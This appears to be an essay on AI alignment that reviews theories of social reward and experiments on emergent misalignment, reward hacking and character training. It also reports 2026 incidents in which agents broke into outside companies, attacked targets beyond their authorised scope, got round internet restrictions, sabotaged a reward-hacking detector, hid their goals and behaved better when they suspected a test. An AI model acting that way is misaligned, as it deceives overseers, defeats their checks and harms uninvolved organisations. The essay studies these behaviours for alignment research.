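In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what would happen if programmers did copy human social rewards into an AI. Sympathy reward alone might produce an AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and so strapped everyone to a table and gave them heroin. He thinks approval reward would restrain the AI by adding pride and respect for what people actually want. Sympathy reward would override everything else if it were strong enough and have no effect if it were weak enough, so some strength in between should be useful, but nobody knows what that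 strength is.

An AI with these rewards could still care about the wrong things. The innate detectors in Byrnes's theory reliably respond to people's families and not to bacteria. People's sympathy for things between those extremes varies a lot, and some people care about the feelings of flies. An AI might sympathise with too few things and treat humans as we treat bacteria, or sympathise with too many and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Programmers could build detectors for human faces and speech fairly easily, but those would only give the AI a starting point, which later learning could change.

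Byrnes was long undecided about a second danger. People may be honest and considerate partly for fear of getting caught, and he notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out. An AI far more capable than people could make plans that were practically impossible to discover, so this restraint might disappear. An AI that simply wanted admiration might find it easiest to alter people's brains so that they adored it.

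But people also try to live up to standards that nobody can enforce. Some care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whose approval they can't get through manipulation. Byrnes worries about being caught in lies that wouldn't upset anyone, yet doesn't mind annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as an honest person. He thinks motives like this can survive great differences in power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

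How an AI acquires its values matters because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. People react to how someone comes across, so an AI seeking approval would get quicker feedback on appearances. Byrnes tentatively suggests instead giving the AI an innate dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding things. He thinks this could lead it to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then to take pride in doing so itself. He bases the idea partly on his own temperament and says the mechanism sounds convoluted. Nobody has tested it. How reliable pride is also remains unclear from history, because people with great power differ so much.

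### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Experiments with existing language models test whether training on one kind of conduct affects conduct elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with hidden security flaws. The examples never mentioned ethics. Afterwards, the model sometimes recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set that the team had fixed beforehand. The original model almost never did.

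In the most informative comparison, the training examples kept the insecure code, but users requested it for a class on security. This training produced almost no general misconduct, so the bad code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned from the difference between deceiving a user and helping one. In the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the worst-affected model gave bad answers about 50% of the time.

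Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a direction in its activity associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. The model behaved worse when they strengthened this direction and better when they suppressed it. They also repaired a badly behaved model with about 120 examples of good code. This suggests that pretraining gives a model several possible ways of behaving, and that a small amount of further training can shift it from one to another.

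The result is encouraging because good conduct may spread as easily as bad. But if 120 examples can restore good conduct, a similar amount of careless training might undo it. These experiments therefore raise doubts about whether a chatbot's good behaviour is stable enough to count as a value.

Rewards can have a similar effect even when nobody supplies examples of deceit. *Reward hacking* means getting the reward without doing the task, for instance by making tests pass for a program that doesn't work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those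 tasks.

When the team asked the model to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to have better goals than it did. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out tasks over many steps.

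The team then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time it could, but the misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The rewards and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same, but cheating no longer counted as breaking the rules.

This fits Turner's claim that what a reward teaches depends on the thoughts behind the action. A model that cheats with permission learns something different from one that cheats while knowing it shouldn't. A simpler account is that the model learned what sort of character cheats in each situation from the people and fictional machines in its training text. Both accounts make experience important, and neither needs innate moral rules. But the second depends heavily on text by people who already had moral ideas.

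### Training for good character

If bad conduct spreads because a model takes on a bad character, developers could try to give it a good one. Cameron Tice and colleagues tried this during pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on texts with different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents in which AI systems behaved badly made the models choose bad actions more often when asked what they would do. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

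This is a large effect for a change in training text, and it supports Millidge's view that much of what a learner values can come from culture. But the models were small, and the team measured only the choices they made in written scenarios. Those choices may not match how the models would act, just as a person who has read many stories about brave firefighters might say they would enter a burning building but not do it.

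Other attempts use post-training. In *Open Character Training* (November 2025), Sharan Maiya and colleagues gave three models a range of characters, some kind and some malicious, by training them on written descriptions of each character and on the models' own reflections about it. It was harder for users to make a model drop a trained character than the same character given only as instructions. Anthropic uses a long written account of the character it wants its Claude models to have. These methods clearly affect how a model talks and what it says it cares about, but the tests mostly don't show what it would do if it could gain something by misbehaving.

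Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to testing this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to recall and reason about written principles against secretly deceiving or undermining the people they worked for. They then tested the models in varied situations designed to elicit such behaviour, many of them unlike the training examples. The rate of covert misconduct fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

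Part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests. After training, they remarked more often in their reasoning that someone might be evaluating them, and they misbehaved less when they thought so. When the researchers made such remarks less frequent, misconduct increased. A model can know how it should behave and still behave that way only when it suspects a test. The training probably did more than teach the models to recognise tests, but the experiment couldn't show how much more.

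### Conduct outside the questionnaire

An incident in July 2026 provided evidence from much more capable agents. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran its own investigation and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

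METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, more than to steal the answers. That motive is neither malicious nor especially alien. But nearly any of these agents could presumably have explained why breaking into an uninvolved company was wrong, so they seem not to have acted on what they knew. The setting may have contributed, since OpenAI had asked them to attack *something*. About 500 agents didn't join, though not necessarily on principle.

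Other developers' models have done similar things. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. We can't tell from the number of break-ins alone whether the models mistook the organisations for part of an exercise or made a different kind of error, knowing they were real and carrying on.

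The UK's AI Security Institute counted such actions in simulations. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's separate safeguards against cyberattacks, so these rates aren't estimates of what ordinary users would see. The newer model may also have succeeded more often because it was more capable, not more willing. Even so, better knowledge of right and wrong evidently hadn't made it safer in this respect.

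The next model had the same problem. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the scope people had authorised. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI also stopped a training run that month in which an agent had got round restrictions on its internet access to consult an outside chatbot.

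These incidents are a biased sample, because people report an agent's misbehaviour but not its ordinary successes. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Many people use AI models every day without anything like this happening. But ordinary use rarely gives a model both the ability and a reason to break into a company, so it provides little evidence about how models behave when they have both.

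Carlsmith also thinks that a safe AI doesn't need to share people's long-term aims. It needs to follow instructions and refuse certain actions, such as deceiving its users or seizing power. Strange motives might be good enough for that, just as an image classifier can be reliable in practice despite making some mistakes that no person would. Getting an AI to behave this way is a more modest goal than giving it human values, and probably an easier one. But it requires the AI to refuse to go beyond its authority, and GPT-6.1 Astra didn't do that reliably.

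### How the three positions have fared

Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that AI would learn what people want without being motivated by it in the right way, and that this difference would matter more as AI became more powerful. The break-ins fit this prediction, as does the model that reasoned about how to hide its goals. The experiments on character fit less well, because fairly simple training on human concepts changed conduct in many situations the training hadn't covered. Yudkowsky would answer that his argument concerns far more powerful systems. That is consistent with what he wrote, but it means that good conduct by today's systems is only weak evidence against him. Mikhail's theory of moral grammar leads to no clear prediction, since it is mainly about how people *judge* actions.

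Pope and Turner expected general learners to pick up broad dispositions from particular experiences, in ways that depend on what the learner is thinking when it gets a reward. The best support for this so far is the effect of telling a model that cheating was allowed. Their account also explains why a model could behave well in conversation and badly as an agent, since a shard is active only in certain contexts. Their expectation that developers could easily control the result has held up less well. Although OpenAI could inspect every weight and choose every reward, hundreds of its agents joined an attack it hadn't intended. In Anthropic's experiment, training helped to produce hidden plans instead of reliably removing them.

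Byrnes expected kindness in language models to come mostly from imitating people, and he expected rewards for outward results to produce agents that care almost only about those results. The difference between polite chatbots and agents preoccupied with how a test will score them roughly fits these expectations. But he has repeatedly declined to predict how language models will develop, so he can't take much credit for it. Pope could also reply that the agents had the wrong rewards and too little experience of dealing honestly with people. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without a reward that depends on how other people feel, then test both in situations where they could gain by cheating and nobody would find out. No laboratory has published such a test with a capable model, partly because, as Byrnes admits, nobody yet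 knows how to write that reward.
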